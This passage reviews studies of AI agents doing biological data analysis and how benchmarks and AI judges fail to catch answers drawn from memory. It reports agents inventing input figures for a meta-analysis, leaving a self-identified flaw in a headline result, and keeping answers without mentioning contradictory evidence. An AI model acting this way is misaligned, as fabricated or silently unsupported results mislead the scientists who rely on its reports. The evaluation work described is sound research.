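Partial results are a problem in the databases biologists use. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, a collection of software that connects agents to scientific databases and programs. They looked for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete, altered or ambiguous information without warning the agent or the user.

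A manual check of 198 test cases across 15 resources confirmed 91 such failures. The failure rate was 53% for both KEGG and Reactome, and 75% for Expression Atlas, a database of gene expression. Most of the failures began before the agent received anything, with 52 caused by the database's own programming interface and another 25 by the ToolUniverse code that passed the results on.

Expression Atlas returned expression values without their units, so the agent had to guess them. Two Reactome services use different numbering systems for species. A search of an electron microscopy structure database returned at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 entries. The agent, which ran on a small Gemini model, generally reported obvious problems such as a refused login, but it often failed to mention that a result might be incomplete.

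Singh and colleagues chose the 198 cases because the documentation or software already suggested a problem, and they warn that the proportions are not representative. The 91 failures therefore do not imply that 46% of ordinary database calls go wrong. The audit did not count how often the agent filled a gap from memory, but it does show that an agent can lack information it needs even when the log records a successful query to KEGG or Reactome.

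#### Invented numbers in a real calculation

Fei and colleagues describe a run in which the agent invented the input data for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several published studies. For one study, the tool that fetched the paper reported that the numbers were in images it could not read, and it would not estimate them.

The agent then wrote its own figures into the code. It assumed that untreated animals in one trial had gained about 2,800 grams and worked out the averages for the other groups from descriptions in the text. The program combined these numbers, which were not real measurements, with figures from other studies and calculated effect sizes, confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047.

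The agent called this step a "reconstruction" in its code, and it used published values for some groups. But someone who read only the p-value would not know that it depended on assumed weights. The same thing could happen in an enrichment analysis if the agent could not read a table of expression changes and typed in plausible values for genes it knew.

Fei and colleagues recorded invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max.

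### Running a sound test and ignoring the result

An agent can also run the analysis correctly and then report a pathway from memory. In that case the log contains the enrichment table, but the reported pathway ranks far down in it or is not significant.

Models rarely ignore a tool's result when it is one clear number. In Soni's benchmark, 17 of the 19 models called the tool and then ignored its value on less than 6% of the questions. The other two, both older Llama 3.1 models, did so on 11% and 30%. Most models were much more likely to skip the tool than to ignore what it returned.

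An agent has more results to lose track of in a longer investigation. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems such as identifying an unknown molecule, finding which metals are dissolved in a solution and working out a hidden electrical circuit. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the hypotheses, tests and evidence in a sample of the runs, along with the links between them. The sample contained 619 tasks according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, but 626 according to the paper's appendix.

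Agents left evidence unused in 68% of these runs. In one example, an agent requested possible structures for a molecule and received a list of 20 that included the correct one. It then guessed structures one by one without going back to the list.

The 68% figure is easy to overinterpret because a run counted if it left even one piece of evidence unused. The labelling rules treated every tool output as evidence, so a run could count for ignoring an unimportant list of files. This may help explain why the rate was higher in routine computing tasks (82%) than in tasks where the agent had to test hypotheses (60%).

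Ríos-García and colleagues also found that agents revised a hypothesis in response to contradictory evidence in only 26% of runs. Some of the other runs may never have produced contradictory evidence, so a better measure of how often agents wrongly kept a hypothesis is the share of runs in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent never resolved the conflict. That share was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

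None of these tasks involved biology, and newer models may do better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models can update probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires and stay consistent over more than ten pieces of data. But those models were asked to update a probability, whereas an agent halfway through a long analysis has to recognise without being asked that a result should change its view.

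Agents may also identify a serious flaw while reviewing their own work and then leave it in place, as happened in 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined. One agent reported that a simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%. In its review, it noted that the neural network was almost certainly broken and called the comparison "uninterpretable", but the 22.4% still appeared at the start of the abstract.

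These studies show that agents neglect evidence, but not that they rely on memory instead. An agent could also ignore a table because it misread or lost track of it. Paired tests on edited data give more direct evidence, and Zhang and Li found that agents often kept their original answer even when the new data supported a different one.

### Writing more than the results support

An over-representation table lists pathways, overlaps and p-values. An agent given such a table might write, "The virus triggered interferon release, which activated STAT1 and slowed viral replication." The table supports a link with interferon genes, but it contains nothing about the order of events, the activity of the STAT1 protein or the growth of the virus. The agent added those from memory. To find such additions, a reader has to search the log for output that supports each statement in the report.

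The added statements may be true, as most of the facts in GPT-4's explanations of gene clusters were, but a reader cannot tell them apart from the experiment's findings.

Ríos-García and colleagues found untested claims in 53% of runs, and in 63% of those that required the agent to form hypotheses. The paper defines an untested claim as a hypothesis that the agent never linked to a test, though Science News describes these as claims without supporting evidence. The paper's definition could include an idea the agent mentioned once and dropped, so some of these claims may not have reached the final answer.

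Fei and colleagues had an AI judge check complete reports against the code and data. It found conclusions that did not follow from the method in 77.5% of the 800 runs, and claims that could not be traced to the code or logs in 60.5%. In one biological example, an agent rebuilt a program that estimates the time on the body's internal clock. Its version gave the same answer for every sample and was right 16.7% of the time, no better than guessing. The agent took this as evidence that the original method relies on special features of biological data, but the likelier explanation was that the rebuilt version did not work.

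The judge's labels matched those of human experts 92% of the time in a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues do not give the agreement for each type of failure, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The comparison between models is more informative. The strongest models invented evidence much less often, but unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. A better model may therefore make up its input data less often but still overstate what the analysis found as often as a weaker one.

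There is no comparable figure for enrichment reports written by agents with tools. Ye's overclaiming check tests for this kind of language, but Ye applied it to a model that had only a gene list.

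## Testing whether an answer follows the data

Suppose two agents analyse the infected lung cells. Both run the same test, find the interferon genes enriched and report interferon signalling. The first agent would have reported any result the test gave, while the second would have named interferon signalling regardless. Their logs and answers are identical on these data, so the difference would appear only if the data changed.

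Zhang and Li give a short proof of this. For any run on the original data, they construct two agents that would both produce exactly that log and answer but would respond differently to edited data. Anyone who scores only the original run, even an expert who reads every line of the log, sees the same material for both agents and must give them the same score.

The proof assumes that the agent read the data. If the log shows that it didn't, one run is enough to tell that the answer was recalled. Confirming that an answer was computed requires changing the data and running the agent again, because a log alone can't confirm it.

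### Earlier controls

The simplest control is to ask the question without supplying the data. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) is a benchmark of 264 tasks, from fields such as sociology and biology, in which an agent analyses datasets and states a hypothesis. Its no-data baseline gives the model only the goal and a description of the dataset. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3 scored 11.5 without the data and between 11.5 and 13.5 with them, excluding runs in which it also received feedback from the answer key. GPT-4o scored about 15 with the data, but without them it refused to guess and scored 0.

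*Agentics 2.0* (2026) gives 33.7 as the best reported result, up from 25 in 2024. But GPT-4o's zero points to a lasting weakness of the no-data baseline, which measures a model's willingness to guess as well as its knowledge. A cautious model can score zero without data and still rely on memory once it has a file to analyse.

A model can also do well without data or recall, because the wording of a question can reveal the answer. *GenoMAS* (2025) divides 20 DiscoveryBench tasks into those that a baseline without analysis could solve and those that it couldn't. The baseline scored about 70 on the nine tasks in the first group, mostly by repeating information already in the question about the variables and their relationship, and about 1.5 on the other 11. A gap between the groups was inevitable because the baseline's own results defined them.

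Another approach is to remove questions that models can answer from memory. For *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) took findings from 2024 and 2025 papers in *Nature* and *Cell*, and kept the 41 that they could reproduce by running code on the published data. They turned these into questions, removed those that language models could solve from their training, and checked the rest by hand. Half of the final 100 questions are open-ended, so an agent can't answer them by ruling out options.

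This filter depends on which models the researchers used for it. A newer model may have been trained on the same papers, and Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing recent papers only partly reduces the risk. The filter also removes the expected findings, so it can't show what an agent does when it can recall a likely answer and should check it, which is the usual situation in a laboratory.

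Luo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried two controls in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, the BAISBench paper. When they withheld the datasets, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. They attributed the above-chance accuracy largely to the prompt, which no longer told the agents to derive their answers from the data. They then restored the instruction and paired each question with an unrelated dataset. Accuracy dropped substantially, and the agents often reported that they had too little information. Luo and colleagues concluded that the instruction effectively makes agents reason from the data.

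That conclusion is too strong, because even an agent that normally relies on memory can decline to answer when the mismatch is obvious, such as when a question about tendons comes with cells from a retina. The instruction was also fairly loose. An example prompt in the January preprint by Luo and colleagues includes a note that some questions "may need some extra knowledge".

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a subtler change in one of its 21 tasks, swapping the labels for single cells and for cells in clusters with tumour cells but leaving the gene measurements unchanged. The task tests whether agents check the labels against the measurements. Many models changed the result back to the expected biology, or followed the data part of the way and then overgeneralised.

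Diks and colleagues do not report how many runs did this, and the answers are hard to interpret because an agent that notices and corrects the swap in the gene measurements could give the same answer as one that recalls the familiar result. But the pattern fits their other tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* describes agents that had to find the T cells most reactive to a melanoma. They often relied on well-known marker genes, although the task called for evidence that the cells had attached to the tumour and multiplied.

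The no-data and shuffled-data controls also give only averages. Zhang and Li found that Claude agents scored 95% with the data and 83% without it, so at least 12 in every 100 answers depended on the data. The averages don't show how the agents reached the other answers, since an agent that could have recalled an answer may still have computed it.

### Three edits of the same dataset

Zhang and Li edit the data behind each question and run the same agent on every version with the same prompt. Before the runs, they register a reference statistic for each question, so they can't later pick one that suits the results. The statistic is a simple calculation that gives the answer the data support. For a question about which gene marks a certain cell type, it is each gene's average expression in those cells minus its average in all other cells, and the gene with the largest difference is the supported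 answer.

They then make three kinds of edit:

- A null edit shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames the cells and donors. The evidence is intact, so the answer should stay the same.
- A withdrawal removes the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene in question or one of the groups that the agent has to compare. The agent should change its answer or say that the data can't decide.
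- A flip makes the data support another option, for example by swapping the values of two genes or by removing many cells of one type. The agent should switch to that option.

After each edit, they recalculate the statistic on every file to confirm that the edit worked. The correct response is therefore known in advance, unlike in the label swap.

An agent can detect an edit from other information in the file. During development, one agent inferred from a file name stored in a compressed file's header that two items had been swapped. The single-cell files also came with precomputed summaries, which would still have shown the original evidence. Zhang and Li now pass every version, including the unedited one, through the same program, which deletes the summaries and writes uniform headers, so an agent can't recognise an edited file by its format.

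### The PECAM1 question

One BAISBench question is which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The correct answer is PECAM1, and the original data support it.

For the withdrawal test, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the file. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left". BAISBench's scoring rule gave this answer full marks.

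For the flip, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so PAX7 appeared to be the endothelial marker. The table shows all 16 runs on this question.

| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a warning that the data could not decide | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
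| All others (11 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

All 16 runs were correct on the original data, but only the three Haiku runs responded properly to both edits. The scoring rule gave full marks to the 11 runs whose answers did not reflect the swap and zero to the five whose answers did.

### Calculating evidence-grounded accuracy

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that are correct on the original data, react to the withdrawal and follow the flip. Let *E* be the original data, *W* the version after withdrawal and *F* the flipped version. Write *a*(*E*) for the agent's answer on the original data, and likewise for the others. If *c* is the key and *c*′ is the answer that the flipped data support, then

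EGA = P[*a*(*E*) = *c*, and (*a*(*W*) ≠ *a*(*E*) or the agent flags *W*), and *a*(*F*) = *c*′].

To flag *W*, the agent must state explicitly that the data do not support an answer. For the PECAM1 question, the result is 3/16 (19%). A strict version of the measure requires this flag, so changing the answer after a withdrawal isn't enough.

The same runs also divide the correct answers by how they respond to the two edits:

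| | Follows the flip | Keeps the original answer after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| **Reacts to the withdrawal** | Derived | Reacts to withdrawal only |
| **Does not react to the withdrawal** | Eliminated | Recalled |

A few runs fit none of these because they switch to a third option after the flip or give no answer. Only the derived answers count towards evidence-grounded accuracy.

An agent can still find the right option by elimination, because a withdrawal removes the evidence for that option but leaves the evidence against the wrong ones. The agent may check the other three genes, find that none fits and choose the fourth. It has then used the data, but not to test the gene it names. It may also rule out the other three from memory, without opening the file, because PDGFRB, TRDN and PAX7 are well-known markers of other cell types.

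The names of the four groups describe behaviour. Zhang and Li caution that a "recalled" answer is one that behaves as if it came from memory, since nobody observed the reasoning.

### How the agents did

Only 22 of BAISBench's 193 discovery questions can be answered by computing a single statistic from the supplied data. For four of those 22, the data did not support the answer key. One of the four concerned a gene, APOA4, that was missing from the files. Panigrahi and colleagues had already criticised BAISBench because one language model wrote its questions without human oversight. The published version of BAISBench describes an expert who reviewed and revised every question, but some faults evidently remained.

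That left 18 questions from 13 studies. Zhang and Li added four statistical genetics problems from GeneBench-Pro, which uses synthetic data with known correct values.

They tested five models in three scaffolds (software that runs a model as an agent). Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each of these models answered every version of each question three times. Biomni, a biomedical agent, ran Sonnet 5 once on each version. The agents had no web access, and an audit of all 2,944 runs found no attempts to reach the benchmark's answers or files outside the sandbox.

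The table gives the results for the 18 single-cell questions.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Flagged the withdrawal | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
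| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 28% | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% accuracy but 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. Random variation does not explain the drop, because after a null edit these agents gave the same answer in 98% of cases, the same rate as when they repeated a run.

When the evidence was withdrawn, the agents often noticed but answered as before. The Claude agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. They had little choice, because every listed option was a definite answer. After a withdrawal, the Claude agents still received 77% of the available credit under BAISBench's scoring.

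A flip is a fairer test because the data do support one of the options. The Claude agents switched to that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

About one in five correct answers followed the elimination pattern, and a similar share followed the recall pattern. Most of the agents' knowledge seems to be about the questions themselves. When Zhang and Li withheld both the data and the study description, the Claude agents still answered 78% correctly.

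The agents with the highest accuracy had some of the lowest evidence-grounded accuracy. Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly on the original data, yet followed the evidence less consistently than Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent. Six agents are too few to establish that knowing more makes a model less attentive to data, and the correlation is not statistically significant. Haiku also gained credit for changing its answers after a withdrawal without saying why. Under the strict version of the measure, all six agents' scores fall to between 17% and 28%, though the order remains reversed.

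### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore a flip because it analyses data poorly, or because it already expects a particular answer. Zhang and Li separated these explanations by anonymising the genes in ten of the questions. They gave each gene its own meaningless code, such as G21386, and used that code in place of the gene's symbol throughout the data, question, options and background text. They also deleted columns that could reveal a gene's identity, such as its Ensembl number. The reference statistic still supported the same options.

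| Claude agents, ten questions | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed the flip | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the original answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Without data, the agents now did little better than guessing among four options. With data, they were about as accurate as before, so they had been able to do the analysis all along. They also followed nearly every flip. The GPT agents changed in the same way.

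The anonymisation result is the study's best evidence that prior knowledge competes with the data. A cruder comparison, using only real gene names, does not show this. Agents followed 62% of flips when they had answered the question correctly without data, and 57% when they hadn't. If memory were the whole explanation, the first figure should be lower. Anonymisation is the more direct test because it compares the same questions with and without the names, but it also removes other cues. Zhang and Li present prior knowledge as an important explanation without ruling out others.

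Hiding the names did not stop agents from answering by elimination. When the right gene was missing from the file, an agent could check the three other codes, find that none fitted and choose the missing one. Hiding the names also did not always stop the models from answering from memory. They still answered one question correctly in 80% of runs without data, because they recognised the study from its background description and recalled that genes linked to an eye disease are active in a certain type of retinal cell.

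*GenoMorph* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy on questions about genetic disease. The accuracy of a Qwen3 language model without a separate component for DNA sequences fell by 39.66 percentage points when codes replaced the names of genes and other molecules. A drop like this shows that a model was using the names, but a flip is needed to show whether the names also led it away from the evidence.

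*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) keeps the data fixed and changes the labels instead. The researchers first measure what an agent already believes, then give it the same numbers each time and ask, for example, whether a vaccine, alcohol or an unnamed exposure "X" causes throat cancer. If the conclusions differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the labels must be the cause. This test is easier to set up than a flip because nobody has to edit the measurements, but it can't show whether an agent would respond if the evidence changed.

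#### Problems with little to remember

The agents also had no remembered answer for the four synthetic problems, and they usually got the numbers wrong. Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its runs on the original data, Sonnet 5 passed 17% and Haiku 4.5 passed none.

The agents' answers still tended to change with the data. In one problem, the agent compares the strength of a DNA loop in cases and controls, and the correct difference is 2.40. Opus 5.5 calculated 1.87. Zhang and Li then swapped the cases and controls, which changes the correct answer to −2.40, and Opus 5.5 calculated −1.87. Its answer reversed exactly as the data did, but it scored zero both times because its estimates were too far off.

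They call it transform consistency when the agent's answer changes as the edit requires, even if the original answer was wrong. The Claude agents achieved this in 53% of runs, slightly more often than two runs on the same unedited data agreed (47%). The agents had little to recall, so the quality of their analysis seems to have limited them.

In two of the problems, Zhang and Li shuffled the genetic data or the measured traits to remove any real association. The agents also missed this change. They fitted a model and reported a result near zero, but none of them mentioned that the signal was gone.

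### What the scores and judges reward

Zhang and Li used the same runs to test the scoring. They paired runs on flipped data so that one had followed the flip and the other hadn't, then calculated how often the run that followed it scored higher, counting ties as half. The result would be close to 1 for a good scoring method and 0.5 for one unaffected by the difference. BAISBench's scoring rule gave 0.11, which means the run that hadn't followed the flip usually scored higher.

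This is expected from a rule that only compares answers with a fixed key. An AI judge that reads the log might do better, since the log contains the contradictory result. Zhang and Li gave two judges the question, the original key, a shortened log and the final answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.10.

This test is harder for the judges than normal use, where the key and the data should agree. Here the key was wrong for the flipped data, and nobody told the judges about the edit. But a judge is supposed to add something by reading the analysis, and these judges mostly checked whether the answer matched the key.

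The judges also scored answers generously when the relevant data had been removed. One question asks which gene becomes more active in deep tooth decay. With all the deep-decay cells removed, three agents, each in a different scaffold, stated that the samples were missing but still answered VCAM1, based on the gene's known function. The Opus judge gave all three 7 out of 10.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that their scores are right. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.91, even though both preferred the wrong runs. Diks and colleagues had four AI judges score logs against a list of important steps, and the scores correlated at 0.90 on average. Yet runs that reached the wrong conclusion averaged 58.7%, compared with 75.9% for runs that reached the right one. Some of the credit given to the wrong runs is fair, because they included good intermediate work, and Diks and colleagues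 use these scores only to diagnose problems.

Agreement with human graders doesn't show that an answer came from the data either. Panigrahi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with those of 11 specialists on 25 answers, and the marks differed by at most one point out of five on 23 of them. But the specialists, like GPT-4o, only compared each final answer with a reference answer.

Each agent had to report how well the data supported its answer, and these reports were more informative. After a flip, agents reported full support in 84% of the runs that followed the new evidence, but in only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer. A user who separately asks an agent how well the data support its answer may learn something the answer leaves out.

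### What the repairs fixed

Zhang and Li tried three changes to the scoring, and each dealt with a different failure.

| Change | What it fixed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| An extra option saying that the data are insufficient | Credit for the original answer after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31% | After a flip, that credit fell only from 30% to 21% |
| A judge prompt that requires support from the agent's own analysis | The judge's preference for runs that followed the flip rose from 0.11 to 0.82 | The judge still gave some credit after withdrawal |
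| Credit for transform consistency | Answers that moved with the data no longer looked the same as answers that ignored them | It works only if the exact effect of the edit is known, and a consistent answer can still be wrong |

The extra option worked because some agents could already detect that the evidence was missing. In one question, Sonnet 5 reported that the gene TMPRSS2 was missing from the file, called its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation", and got full marks. When offered the extra option on the same data, it chose that option. No agent chose it on the original data, where the evidence was present, so it did no harm there. It helped least with questions about marker genes, where agents kept eliminating the alternatives. It can't help much with flips because the flipped data are sufficient to answer the question.

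The stricter judge prompt takes little extra work because it runs on existing logs. It requires the judge to give unsupported answers low scores even when they match the key. The marks for the three VCAM1 answers fell from 7 to 3, which is better but still generous for a comparison in which one group had no cells.

A benchmark would need several of these changes together. Zhang and Li point out that without the edited datasets, nobody could have checked whether any of the changes worked.

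### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

A biologist who saw PAX7 in every endothelial cell, with the other endothelial genes looking normal, would suspect a labelling error. Years of independent experiments support PECAM1 as the marker, and one odd file is weak evidence against them. On this view, the test may penalise an agent for good judgement when it keeps its answer after a flip.

Some runs fit this description well. In one flip, Zhang and Li moved the expression of RHO from rods to cones, the two kinds of light-sensitive cell in the eye. RHO encodes the light-sensitive protein of rods. Sonnet 5 found the gene highest in cones, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated", and chose rods, as many specialists would have done. It explained that its answer came from known biology.

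Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. They also looked separately at flips that seem biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. There is no exact textbook figure for how many cells of each type a sample should contain, so agents have less reason to suspect an error. The agents followed these flips in 67% of runs, only slightly more than the overall 61%. They also distrusted data selectively, declaring the data faulty when the results contradicted the expected answer.

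The reply is convincing for the silent runs, because an agent that finds contradictory evidence and doesn't report it has failed its user, even if its answer about the gene is correct. It is less convincing for runs like the one on RHO, where the agent reported what the data showed, its own conclusion and why the two differed. That is close to what a good analyst would write, yet it scores zero on evidence-grounded accuracy, the same as an agent that never examined the data. The measure is therefore best read as a test of whether answers follow the supplied data, and someone choosing between agents should also check how many of the failures were honestly explained.

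### How far the results reach

Zhang and Li covered only 18 single-cell questions, and anonymised only ten of them, because they built and checked every edit by hand and each version needed its own runs. Opus 5.5 followed 59% of flips, but with so few questions the 95% interval runs from 39% to 80%. Two of the questions also allow a second reasonable analysis, although excluding them raises the share of flips that the Claude agents followed only from 61% to 65%. No human experts have checked the AI judges' marks.

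The questions also come from published studies, whose results an agent is most likely to recall. An agent may be less able to predict the result from memory when the data are unpublished, but it may still recall what such experiments usually find, such as an interferon response to a virus.

The multiple-choice format probably affects the results in both directions. Agents can eliminate options and must pick one, so the format may exaggerate how often they would give unsupported answers in an open report. It also lists the flipped answer among the four options, whereas in an open question the agent would have to find that unexpected answer itself.

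None of the 18 questions asks for an enrichment analysis. The closest are two questions about genes whose activity differs between conditions. The Claude agents did worst on these, following 17% of flips. Two questions are too few to support a conclusion, but they give no reason to expect the agents to do better on enrichment analysis.

The edits would also have to change. Most of these questions depend on one gene or one type of cell, so deleting a gene can remove all the evidence for an answer. But deleting one of the 24 interferon genes that rose in the infected lung cells would leave 23 out of 59, so an agent would still be right to report interferon signalling.

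## Building an enrichment benchmark that memory cannot pass

An enrichment result usually depends on many genes, so a benchmark author can change the correct answer only by changing the measurements of a whole gene set. The author also has to know the correct answer beforehand and ensure that the model can find it only in the data. Several biology benchmarks have solved parts of this problem. They cover far more than enrichment, but an author can borrow from their designs and learn from their mistakes.

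### Choosing data with a known answer

Published studies are the most realistic source. BixBench gives agents real biological datasets and asks short research questions about them. According to Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), accuracy in the original BixBench paper was about 21%. Phylo's own agent, Biomni Lab, scored 52.2% on the full benchmark in February 2026.

Phylo then looked into why agents got questions wrong. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake, such as confusing upregulated with downregulated genes in a pathway analysis. Other questions left out something the agent needed to know, such as whether to run GSEA or ORA. In a third group, the reference answer was wrong, for example because the person who wrote it had run DESeq2 on already normalised data or had dropped samples without saying so.

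With help from domain experts, Phylo removed or repaired faulty questions and released a set of 50, BixBench-Verified-50. Phylo's agent, Biomni Lab, scored 88.7% on it, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 65.3%, up from 39.5% on the full benchmark. These gains don't show how much of BixBench was faulty, because Phylo chose and edited the questions while Biomni Lab was competing. The February scores are also out of date, since Wizwand's results page, *Quantitative reasoning and autonomous analysis on BixBench-Verified-50 Full set* (2026), lists Claude Code at 90% in May.

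*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) uses published studies on a much larger scale. An agent receives a study's raw data, 67 GB per task on average, with instructions on which methods to use. The agent must then rebuild the study's result tables.

A benchmark author can also use real data and hide where they came from. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* introduces CompBioBench, whose tasks use synthetic or modified data and real datasets with scrambled or deleted sample descriptions. BioMysteryBench also uses data with the descriptions deleted. In an enrichment task, renaming a sample from "interferon_24h" to "group 2" removes an obvious hint, but it also hides the treatment and time point, which every scientist knows about their own experiment.

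The third option is to simulate everything. For *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) wrote programs that generate each dataset, so they know what causes every pattern in it. The main reason, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), is that real data often allow several defensible analyses, so a benchmark built on them may mark an agent wrong for choosing a different but equally reasonable cut-off. Li and Ho concede that their data lack the scale, documentation gaps and irregularities of real studies.

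| Benchmark | Size | Highest score listed | What limits recall | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 questions | 90% (May 2026) | Answers depend on a specific analysis | Low |
| BixBench3 | 20 tasks, 138 result tables | 52% (October 2026) | Full tables are hard to remember, and agents cannot fetch the papers | Low, though the methods are prescribed |
| CompBioBench | 100 tasks | 83% (2026) | Hidden or altered sample descriptions | The agent lacks ordinary context |
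| GeneBench-Pro | 129 problems | 37% (September 2026) | No published result exists | High |

The BixBench3 figure is for Gemini 4 Argon and comes from Edison Scientific's leaderboard, *BixBench3* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 are within about two points of it. The CompBioBench score is for GPT-5.4 in Codex, which got 59% on that benchmark's hardest questions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on those, with 69%. The GeneBench-Pro score is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which leaves out the Claude Fable models because they refuse most of the questions.

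Simulating the data doesn't by itself prevent recall. If an author simulates a virus infection and plants a strong interferon response, any model can answer the item from memory. GeneBench-Pro avoids textbook examples for this reason, but its 21 subdomains do not include gene set enrichment.

For enrichment, a good compromise is to start with a real count matrix and move measurements between gene sets. This keeps the real noise and most of the real correlation between genes, which simulations easily get wrong, and the benchmark's author still knows the answer.

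### Closing the other routes to the answer

An agent with web access can look up the paper on a dataset instead of analysing the data. To prevent this, Koch and colleagues sent all web traffic through a gateway. An agent could install ordinary software freely, but for anything else it had to submit the web address and a reason, and a language model screened each request. Their instructions prohibit papers, supplements and processed results but allow reference resources such as MSigDB and KEGG. An enrichment benchmark could use the same rule, which would let the agent fetch gene sets without giving it access to the paper's conclusions.

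A gateway can't block what the model learned in training. Four of the 20 source papers in BixBench3 date from 2021 to 2024, and Koch and colleagues don't report a baseline in which the model answers without the data. Recall probably explains little of the scores, because remembering a whole table of measurements is much harder than remembering a pathway's name, but running that baseline would have settled the question with little extra work.

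Benchmarks can also leak after release. The questions and input files for CompBioBench have been public since April, when *CompBioBench v1* (2026) appeared. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* warns that people have uploaded records of solved tasks, which other agents might find. Li and Ho published only ten of their 129 problems, gave 50 to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and kept the other 69 private. They also ran the agents without internet access.

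Gene names can also prompt recall, so Zhang and Li replaced them with codes. This method cannot be used for an item that starts from raw reads, as in BixBench3, because the agent needs the gene sequence in each read to match it to a gene, and that match reveals the gene's identity. The item has to start from a count matrix, so it cannot test how well the agent processes reads.

### Choosing what to grade

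Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they show the agent the right answer and let it eliminate the others. Open questions avoid this, although the grader then has to decide whether "response to low oxygen" and "HIF-1 signalling" are the same pathway. The two may contain quite different genes. Asking for the exact identifier of a gene set in a supplied library removes the ambiguity.

The name of a gene set is also the part of an enrichment result that a model can most easily reproduce from memory. The output table is harder to reproduce because its numbers are specific to the experiment.

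BixBench3 shows how to grade tables automatically. The score for a typical table is the product of three numbers, which measure how well the agent recovered the right rows, how well it recovered the right columns, and how closely the values agree. An agent that scores 0.95 for rows, 1 for columns and 0.84 for values gets 0.95 × 1 × 0.84 = 0.798 for the table, just short of the 0.80 needed to pass.

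The row score is an F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra entries. If the published table lists 40 significant pathways and the agent also lists 40, of which 30 match, F1 is 2 × 30 / (40 + 40) = 0.75. At that score, the table fails even if every number in it is correct.

Koch and colleagues set the pass mark using 25 tables that experts had rated from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 meant that any differences did not change the main interpretation. Tables with those ratings scored 0.80 on average, and this became the pass mark. Some tables that the experts found acceptable must therefore have scored below it, so the benchmark is probably somewhat strict.

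The 13 models in the paper passed 30% of the tables that come directly from raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those three or more steps away. Pathway enrichments belong to the last group, but Koch and colleagues don't report a separate pass rate for them. Errors that accumulate over a long analysis probably explain part of this pattern, but they can't explain all of it, because the tables closest to the raw data were harder than those two steps away.

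Automatic grading can also penalise an agent for trivial mistakes. Claude Opus 5 came seventh, largely because it used the wrong output format in three tasks. In one, it replaced the required column names with its own, and the grading program treated the columns as missing. Without those three tasks, it would have come second, 0.003 behind the leader. Following instructions matters, but an author testing whether an agent can analyse data should record format errors separately.

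A more serious problem is that the published enrichment table may be wrong. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark inherits any errors in its source papers. Wrong backgrounds are a likely source of error, since few of the published ORAs that Wijesooriya and colleagues surveyed described an appropriate one. A benchmark that uses a faulty table as its answer key may fail an agent that chooses the correct background and pass one that repeats the original mistake. The benchmark's author should therefore rerun the enrichment analysis instead of copying the published table.

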